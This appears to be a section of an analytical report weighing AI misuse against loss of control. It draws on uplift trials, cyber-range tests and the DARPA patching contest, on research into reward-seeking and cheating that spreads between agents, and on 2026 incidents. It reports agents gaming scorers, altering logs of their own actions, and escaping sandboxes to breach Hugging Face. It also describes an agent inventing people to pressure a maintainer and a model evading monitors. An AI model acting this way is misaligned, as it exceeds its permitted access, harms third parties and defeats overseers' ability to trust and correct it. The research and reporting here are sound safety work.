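Developers can run smaller and faster trials if participants only have to write a plan. In April 2026, Anthropic reported one in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had up to 16 hours to write complete instructions for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the whole procedure.

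| AI model | Biologists | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

Six biologists with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. This is stronger evidence of uplift than the novice trial, but participants produced written plans, not laboratory results. Every plan had critical failures, and the best had two. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable.

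The groups were too small to rank the models reliably. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because the two trials gave people different numbers of days to use their 16 hours. Mythos Preview also wrote five plans by itself, averaging 4.0 critical failures, so there is no sign that the biologists improved on what the model could do alone.

Going from 6.6 critical failures to 4.3 doesn't make a plan work, since one is enough to ruin it. The reduction might still help a team that can try again, because it would have fewer errors to find and correct and so would finish sooner. The trial measured first drafts, so it can't show how quickly a team would correct its errors.

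In another test in the same report, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders found that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. That test had no comparison group using only the internet, so the conclusion about how much the model helped depends on the graders' judgement. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results of both tests, which is a reason for outside groups to run similar ones.

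### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Researchers can test hacking ability without a laboratory and often without human participants. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI agents a simulated network, known as a cyber range, and measures how far they get. One range involves a 32-step attack on a company's network, and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Long sequences are harder than single puzzles because an agent has to use the result of each step in the next.

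AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Models performed better when they used more computing power during an attempt. Each tenfold increase brought a similar improvement, and the study found no point at which more computing power stopped helping. An attacker with more money can therefore get more out of the same model, and a test with a small budget will understate what the model can do.

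No model had completed both ranges before Mythos Preview. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate attack in 3 of 10. The gap between 6 and 3 is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the better attacker, because two models with the same 45% success rate would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons.

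For defenders, it matters more that both models could succeed at all. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and failures have no consequences, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^10). At a real company, a failed attempt may alert the security staff, who can then block the next one. Results from a simulated network are weak evidence of how often that would happen.

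AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports an AISI estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, even before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to about six hours in a year.

Such estimates get less reliable as models improve. AISI limits how much text a model can process during these tests. Without the limit, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, models would succeed too often for the institute to estimate how long a task they can manage. AISI also warned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

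By September 2026, some tests could no longer measure further improvement. OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so the test can't show how far Astra exceeds its requirements or whether the next model is better still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of the company's models to reach that level. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

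These tests measure what an agent can do once it has been given a goal, whereas uplift trials compare people using AI with people using other tools. The tests are relevant to both misuse and loss of control, because an agent that can move through a network on a criminal's orders could also do so in pursuit of its own goals.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

The same skill can help defenders. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, in which teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, calls it the largest of its kind. For the final, the organisers hid 70 new flaws in 54 million lines of real open-source code. DARPA reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per flaw.

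| Round | Planted flaws | Found | Patched | Share of found flaws patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, 2024 | 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) | 68% |
| Final, 2025 | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) | 80% |

The semifinal figures come from slides the AIxCC organisers presented at the end of the contest. The two rounds used different challenges, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress, but finding and patching both improved a great deal within a year. Patching was behind finding in both rounds.

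That gap matters because finding a flaw helps an attacker straight away, while a defender also has to fix it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for zero-days shows the effect. Suppose an attacker and a defender each find 54 of the 70 flaws at random. If the defender patches all 54, the attacker can expect to have 54 × (1 − 54/70), or about 12, that still work. If the defender patches only 43, the attacker can expect about 21. If the attacker had instead found exactly the same 54 flaws as the defender, the 11 unpatched ones would still work.

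Even these figures may overstate what defenders can do, because they combine the work of seven teams. A company running only one of the systems could not expect to find all 54.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. CyberScoop reports that the teams patched 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. According to DARPA, maintainers had found and patched one of those six themselves at about the same time. Six flaws are too few to prove that C is harder to repair, but an overall patching rate could hide groups of software that get little protection.

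AISI's results and DARPA's can't be combined into a score for attack against defence, because DARPA's contest ended in 2025, before the models that completed AISI's ranges existed, and repairing a program is a different job from defending a company's network. The contest alone comes closer to a fair comparison. Teams in the final could earn credit both for an input that triggered a flaw and crashed the program and for a patch that removed the flaw, so they attempted an early step of an attack and the repair on the same code. Running current models on that code would show whether patching has since caught up with finding flaws.

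### Models that try to please their grader

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI cyber tests in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find hidden text in simulated systems. All five sometimes took shortcuts or did things the rules explicitly prohibited. Scores from such tests can therefore reflect a model's ability to get around the task as well as its ability to do it.

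Training may encourage this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell which it has learned by watching its behaviour.

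Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other's, the reverse is true. The researchers then gave both copies the same task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

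They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. Documents describing a grader that rewards honesty made it honest. The other documents didn't make it dishonest, since it broke the promise about as often before it had read any. A developer could get good behaviour from such a model by convincing it that its honesty affected its score, but might lose that behaviour once the model concluded that nobody was scoring it.

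Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions were simply more suggestible. They gave the models conflicting preferences from various authorities on trivial questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, behaviour changed much less between versions. The method also produced correct results for three models the researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular authority.

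The results apply to coding tasks and to versions of o3 that OpenAI didn't release. Safety training might have reduced the effect, and newer models may behave better. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra says that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Højmark and colleagues give a reason to be careful with such results. A model that optimizes for high scores will also do so on alignment tests, so a high score can't distinguish it from a model that does what its developers want. OpenAI noted that not observing failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in every setting. It also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to try. Both findings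 make it harder to rely on the gradual trust that Narayanan and Kapoor propose.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most behaviour tests examine one model at a time, though companies increasingly use agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether teammates influence one another. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to get round the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete, and counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test anyway.

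These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments. They come from several experiments with slightly different set-ups.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only teammates' honest work | 4% |
| Saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| Saw a cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |

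Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may just show agents a method that works. There is evidence for both. When agents working alone read that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen a cheat. Only 4 of 68 did so in teams whose instructions left that sentence out, which suggests that agents respond to permission. But most agents also copied a cheat that an automatic check had labelled as rejected, which suggests that they were learning a method too.

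Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so whether cheating would spread in practice depends on how often one appears by itself. At the 7% rate for agents working alone, a team of 16 would have about a 69% chance of producing at least one cheat (1 − 0.93^16). In another experiment, only 2 of 314 agents in teams cheated before anyone's work was visible, a rate that would give a team of 16 about a 10% chance. The wording of the instructions and the problem itself seem to make a large difference to how often agents cheat.

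The effect also has limits. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, against 32% of those that hadn't). When a new agent took over with only written notes, most of that difference disappeared.

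Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so the behaviour isn't inevitable. This doesn't establish that one company's models are always better, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Warnings worked well if they came early. When the record showed one cheat and no verdict on it, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted a cheat, though, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it has passed tests the agents can't see. This form of adaptation against misalignment doesn't require a better model.

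Gaming a faulty test is very far from escaping human control. The experiments matter for loss of control because agents that behave well separately may not behave well together. The hypothetical calculation of expected harm treated 1,000 deployments as independent risks unless they all ran the same model. Vaid's agents did run the same model, but whether they followed the rule still depended on what their neighbours had just done, which testing a single copy would not have shown.

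### Why the results don't fit on one scale

A careless reader could set 94% of agents cheating beside 5.2% of novices finishing the core tasks, and conclude that misaligned AI is the bigger threat. The comparison would be as meaningless as setting the share of drivers who speed beside the share of burglars who can open a safe. Each experiment informs a different factor in the calculation of expected harm:

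| Experiment | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials | How much more often a willing person succeeds with AI | Capability, for misuse |
| Simulated attacks | How often an agent completes an attack that someone sets it | Capability, for both threats |
| AI Cyber Challenge | The share of planted flaws that AI finds and patches | Defences |
| Behaviour tests | How often a model departs from instructions in a staged setting | Harmful behaviour, for loss of control |

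The factors multiply, so a high value for one is weak evidence about the total unless the others are known. None of these experiments measures how many people want to attack, how many agents have the chance to do damage, or how much damage would follow.

Turning even a precise measurement of uplift into an estimate of harm would take several more steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future version of the novice trial found that AI made people five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Fivefold uplift could double the total risk if, for example, novices accounted for a quarter of it and the rest came from people who gained nothing from AI (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2).

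Behaviour tests need a similar conversion. Researchers choose situations where bad behaviour is possible and easy to recognise, and these may be rare in ordinary work. All of Vaid's main problems included a faulty test. If only one in 1,000 real tasks had one, a 7% rate of cheating would produce 7 cases in 100,000 tasks. But a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would at work, so the true number could also be higher.

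Researchers could compare the two threats more directly by testing both in the same simulated network. In some runs, a person would tell an agent to break into a protected part of the network. In others, the agent would get an ordinary task that was easier to finish by breaking in, along with an instruction not to. The share of runs that ended in a break-in would then measure the same outcome for misuse and for misalignment. Researchers would still need records of real incidents to learn how often people give such orders, how often agents get such tasks and how much damage the break-ins do.

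## Recorded misuse and recorded loss of control

In 2025 and 2026, spies and criminals used AI to steal data from thousands of organisations. In the same period, AI agents broke into several companies' systems, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. The misuse has done much more damage so far. The agents' behaviour surprised the people running them, and specialists disagree about what it means for more capable systems.

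### Spies and thieves

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of these targets before Anthropic noticed and closed their accounts. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, though some researchers urged caution because outsiders had done little to check such claims.

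Other attackers soon worked the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. These are four of the most serious hacking cases:

| Attacker | Targets | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, apparently the group called Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Hundreds of gigabytes of data, including email from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 national identity records |
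| Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | An airline, an energy company, and software suppliers and their customers | More than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records; data from thousands of other organisations |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Students' personal data from an education company; citizens' names and addresses from a government agency |
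| One French-speaking political activist | European parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

These attackers mainly used AI for labour. The Russian-speaking group used it to research targets, build tools and sort what they stole, and people stepped in mostly to adjust the automated process. When a security product detected one of the group's tools, AI agents reworked the tool until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic thinks that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get round new detections faster than defenders can write them.

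AI also made attacks faster. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another theft, AI agents did nearly all the work, and it took about 34 hours. A company whose security staff review alerts the next morning could still interrupt the 34-hour theft, but not the three-hour takeover. Defenders' exposure is usually measured by the months they need to install a protection, but in cases like these the protection must also work within hours of an attack starting.

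It is harder to say how much of the damage AI caused. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and Anthropic acknowledges that criminals sold stolen data and used it for extortion before they had AI. Anthropic judges that AI has made such crime larger and more severe, but it has no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. The totals in the table therefore include damage that would have happened without AI. The strongest evidence that AI made attackers more capable is the case of the activist, who single-handedly kept up a campaign against many victims. Anthropic thinks this would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

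Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts, strengthened its safeguards and, where appropriate, warned the authorities and other companies. In most of the hacking cases, it acted after the attackers had taken the data. It also could not control what they did next with another company's model or an open-weight one. Several attackers had used access stolen from Anthropic's customers, which saved them money and made their activity look like the customers' own.

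After years of targeting businesses such as hotel booking platforms, a group of Russian-speaking criminals attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not released. They failed, but their attempt is a reason to doubt that defenders will always have new capabilities first, because an attacker who steals access to a model doesn't have to wait for anyone to release or copy it.

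### Attempts that did less harm

The biological cases in the same report are more encouraging. According to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Such work can also lead to vaccines, so the request doesn't prove that anyone planned an attack.

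The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's report that the risks remain manageable because companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards and detection. This adaptation argument holds better for biology, where blocking a request for dangerous research can prevent the harm, than for hacking, where closing a thief's account doesn't recover a terabyte of stolen data.

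Even in biology, the success may not carry over to newer models. Nearly all the misuse in the report involved Claude models below Anthropic's most powerful class. The company was confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. WDBO quotes the company as saying of today's models that "we cannot make that same assurance." Anthropic has responded by restricting a much wider range of biological questions, which will also hinder some legitimate scientists.

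Influence operations try to sway opinion by deceiving people about who is speaking. Anthropic says it disrupted nine of them, which originated in places including Russia, Iran, Africa and Europe. According to WDBO, groups created hundreds of social media accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people, then posted material supporting the same political view over a week.

Anthropic pointed out that an AI company may see a campaign while its operators are still building it, before a social media company has any posts to detect. That gives defenders an advantage, at least against operators who use a closed model. No one knows how many people these campaigns persuaded.

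### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents acting outside their instructions began with a hacking test. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on security problems so difficult that the experts who wrote them suspected a few were impossible. OpenAI found that the agents had also concluded that a few were impossible, and that this seems to have led them to cheat (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Some of the agents could do far more reasoning than OpenAI's products allow, and none had the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public models.

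OpenAI's account and an outside investigation by the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research came out on 26 August. The investigators studied records from about 1,300 agents for 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Until then, people had believed that only one or two agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

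The investigators found that the agents could already produce an answer to any problem, though not by the intended route. They spent most of their effort getting the automatic scorer to accept their answers as legitimate. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although news reports had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. They also altered records of their own actions to hide the cheating. This was reward hacking on a very large scale, and agents joined in gradually, much as cheating spread between teammates in Vaid's experiments.

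The difficulty of the test mattered, as the hardest 22% of the problems made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their board. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by checking that a task is possible before setting agents to work on it for days, although some real tasks will always turn out to be impossible.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI learned of the breach after its victim did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
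|---|---|
| May | The activity that led to the breach begins |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack is at its most intense |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
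| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The alert came 11 days after the main attack began and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI admitted that, with hindsight, some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

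The intruding agents reached only some credentials and internal datasets. OpenAI's defences do not explain this limited reach, because they did not detect the attack while it was happening. The agents were looking for information about a scorer and did not try to destroy anything. Booth notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a Chinese open-weight model helped Hugging Face defend itself against OpenAI's agents. This is a single case, but it supports the claim that wide access to capable models can help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face's chief executive later asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, as reported in ITPro's *Hugging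 Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards within four months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company trained its models without live internet access, monitored everything its most capable research models did, and used teams of models to test its barriers. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

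These measures have already had one real test. In September, two months after the breach, the barrier failed again when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI's monitors detected the model, and the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. This is evidence that OpenAI has adapted, though it comes from the company's own account, and OpenAI doesn't claim that its barriers are impossible to breach.

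### Incidents at AISI and other companies

AISI had a similar problem with its own tests that July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused.

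| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the two companies' models is less informative than it looks, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same problem, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

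AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. But the agents had already been acting on the internet for up to three days, because staff were watching the network in general and nobody had set up monitoring for this evaluation. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on someone paying attention.

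AISI's test setup was partly to blame. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. That mistake is only a partial explanation, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is also unsure whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

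The Washington Examiner reported in August that models at Anthropic and Meta had also escaped containment. Google announced in September that Gemini had hacked three companies' systems in May, according to Millar (2026) in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. Two days earlier, Fried and Sabin (2026) had reported more cases at OpenAI in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

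These loss-of-control incidents happened in different settings from the recorded misuse. Criminals mostly used released models with their safeguards on. In the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, agents had fewer safeguards than the public versions, and no outsider could use the model that led the Hugging Face attack. That fits the earlier point that a misaligned system gives defenders no lead time. It also means that a few organisations could prevent many such incidents by changing how they run tests, but those changes would not stop criminals from misusing released models.

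### A security failure or an alignment failure

Specialists broadly agree about what the agents did but disagree about what went wrong. In September, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) described the events as mainly a security problem in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They write that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They call these methods "AI control", meaning measures that stop an agent from doing harm even if it tries to.

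They also think the incidents support their expectation that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually. The agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, yet they became famous, and the public reacted fiercely to the small amount of damage they did. If future failures follow this pattern, institutions will get several chances to learn from minor incidents, which the adaptation argument depends on.

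California's attorney general takes a similar view of the cause in a lawsuit he filed in November. In the complaint, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has yet tested these allegations.

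Many safety researchers put more weight on the fact that hundreds of agents tried to break in at all. They think better barriers treat a symptom, and that alignment will get harder as agents learn to reason without revealing their plans. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

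OpenAI has moved towards this reading. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and that hacking is only one form such behaviour can take. This interpretation may suit a company accused of careless security, but the outside investigators' evidence about the agents' motives also supports it.

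Both sides have conceded a good deal. Kapoor and Narayanan write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now think it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between attack and defence. They don't regard controlling agents as a solved problem, and they credit safety researchers with keeping pressure on companies. They still think an extra dollar would do more good spent on control than on alignment.

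The other side's concessions are mostly about the facts. OpenAI describes the incident as evidence of what agents can do "without proper safeguards", which implies that safeguards would have helped. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour, that it saw only a few events under very specific conditions, and that ordinary good practice stopped the worst outcomes. In METR and Redwood's findings, the agents were trying to pass a test, which is far from seizing power. Anyone who calls the breach a warning shot also accepts that the danger became visible before it did great harm.

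Both explanations can be true. The agents would not have attacked if they had respected their limits, and sound barriers would have stopped the attacks. The number of breaches is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose agents try to break out in 5% of 10,000 test runs and 1% of those attempts succeed, which gives 500 attempts and 5 breaches. If a more capable model succeeds 10% of the time, the number of breaches rises to 50. Developers could bring it back to 5 by strengthening the barriers until only 1% of attempts succeed, or by reducing attempts from 5% of runs to 0.5%.

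Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that, with the right investment and policies, barriers can keep improving as fast as agents do. The September incident partly supports their view, because monitors caught the model, but it also partly supports their critics, because the barrier failed. The most useful new evidence would be how often agents try to breach barriers, and how often they succeed, over several generations of models. OpenAI already uses teams of models to test its barriers, so it could publish their success rate. It would be harder to learn how often agents try unprompted, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

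The next failure may not be as visible. The Hugging Face agents left tens of thousands of messages and readable reasoning, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view. But a warning helps only if somebody sees it in time. The company running the agents missed the July attack, and the victims noticed it first. The public learned of Google's May incidents only four months later.

### What the counts measure

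One way to compare the two threats is to count past incidents. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, and a tracker at MIT sorts them by cause and intent, using the categories from *The AI risk repository*.

Comparing misuse with loss of control requires using the repository's labels for both intent and cause, and then reading the cases. The repository treats harm as intentional if it is the expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The Hugging Face agents broke in to learn about the scorer, so the breach could count as intentional, with an AI system as the cause. Treating every intentional incident as misuse would then misclassify the best-known loss-of-control incident of 2026. Loss of control also can't include everything that an AI system caused, because some of those incidents are ordinary errors, such as a wrong medical answer.

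The published totals from developers and governments are no easier to compare:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 832 | Accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, March 2025 to March 2026 |
| 9 | Influence operations that Anthropic described, December 2025 to August 2026 |
| At least 80 | Incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped, as California alleges |
| 19 | Actions outside the permitted scope in AISI's tests, 25 to 28 July 2026 |

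The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of attackers' methods are about ten times the 80 alleged escapes. But the two counts are hard to compare, because one criminal can open several accounts and one escape can involve hundreds of agents. A single breach by a ShinyHunters affiliate exposed thousands of organisations but could appear in a database as one incident. AISI warned that even the 19 actions it counted were not separate incidents.

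Most of these numbers also lack a denominator. Anthropic's 832 accounts would be a tiny fraction of all its users, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many test runs produced the alleged escapes. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 give a rate of about 8%, but only for one difficult exercise with the filters off, so it would be wrong to apply that rate to the agents an ordinary company uses to write software.

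### Missing cases

People who misuse AI try to hide it. Anthropic can't see attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, and it described its published cases as the most notable ones, not as typical. AI-assisted crimes may also enter the statistics as ordinary fraud or theft, because the victim sees the loss but not that AI was used.

The public learns of incidents inside AI companies mainly when the companies choose to disclose them. California had a new law on the most advanced models when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Fortune (2026) describes a duty to report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which data theft would seldom create. OpenAI has since asked for a law requiring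 developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives an idea of how many incidents could be missing from the public record. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped more than 80 times. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (Focal News, 2026), the state says that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, and that agents broke into public agencies, schools and small businesses. If that is right, the public record included only about a third of the incidents at the company under the closest scrutiny. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details from investigators, so the state's count may be incomplete too.

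The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. After July, OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests, and AISI began to audit its own. This search must account for part of the autumn rise in reported incidents, some of which happened before the Hugging Face breach. A graph of incidents by date of disclosure would show a sudden increase in the summer of 2026 even if agents had behaved the same way all year.

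These biases affect both threats, and it isn't clear which is undercounted more. People who misuse AI want to stay hidden, but their victims usually complain. When an agent acts without authorisation, there may be no one who could confess and no victim who notices. The harm recorded so far still supports ranking misuse above loss of control, because the gap is so large. Recorded misuse involves millions of payment card records and thousands of affected organisations, while recorded loss of control consists of a few known breaches with limited consequences. Hidden loss-of-control incidents would have to be both numerous and very harmful to reverse that ranking.

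That ranking is very weak evidence about catastrophes. Suppose each incident has the same small chance of becoming one. At 1%, the probability of no catastrophe in 80 incidents would be 45% (0.99^80), and the probability of at least one in the next 100 would be 63%. A chance above about 3.7% is unlikely, because 80 incidents without a catastrophe would then have a probability of less than 5%. The same calculation for the 832 banned accounts gives a limit of about 0.36%.

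The limit per case is lower for misuse, but both limits allow an average of about three catastrophes if the same number of cases occurs again (832 accounts at 0.36% each, or 80 escapes at 3.7% each). Both calculations assume that the future will resemble the past, which is doubtful for either threat. Most of the people behind the banned accounts probably wanted money or information, and the rare person who wants to kill on a large scale may not be among them. The agents of July 2026 were pursuing a better score, and they were weaker than the models released since.

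## Whether software defences are keeping pace

Software is the field where defenders seemed most likely to gain from having the same tools as attackers, and where researchers have the most data. Defenders now find flaws far faster than they did a year ago and repair more of them, but the backlog keeps growing. Large software companies are coping much better than volunteers, small firms and anyone with old equipment.

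### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

A patch protects a computer only once somebody has installed it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's search for software flaws, describes the usual timetable for disclosing a flaw. The finder tells the maintainer, the person or team in charge of the software, and keeps the details private for 90 days. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder waits until about 45 days after its release before publishing them, so that users have time to install it.

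| Step | Who does it | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Researchers, software companies, attackers | Much faster |
| Check that it is real and how serious it is | Security firms, maintainers | Some help, but people still do most of the checking |
| Write and test a patch | Maintainers | Faster for companies that are fixing their own code |
| Install the patch | Everyone who uses the software | Little, because organisations have to test patches and keep their systems running |

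Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if later steps such as patching can keep up. Suppose a maintainer can patch ten flaws a month and gets eight reports, so no backlog forms. If AI tools raise the number of reports to 80, the maintainer still patches ten, and the backlog grows by 70 a month. The flaws were there before the reports, but attackers with similar tools can now find them too.

### What earlier attacks led people to build

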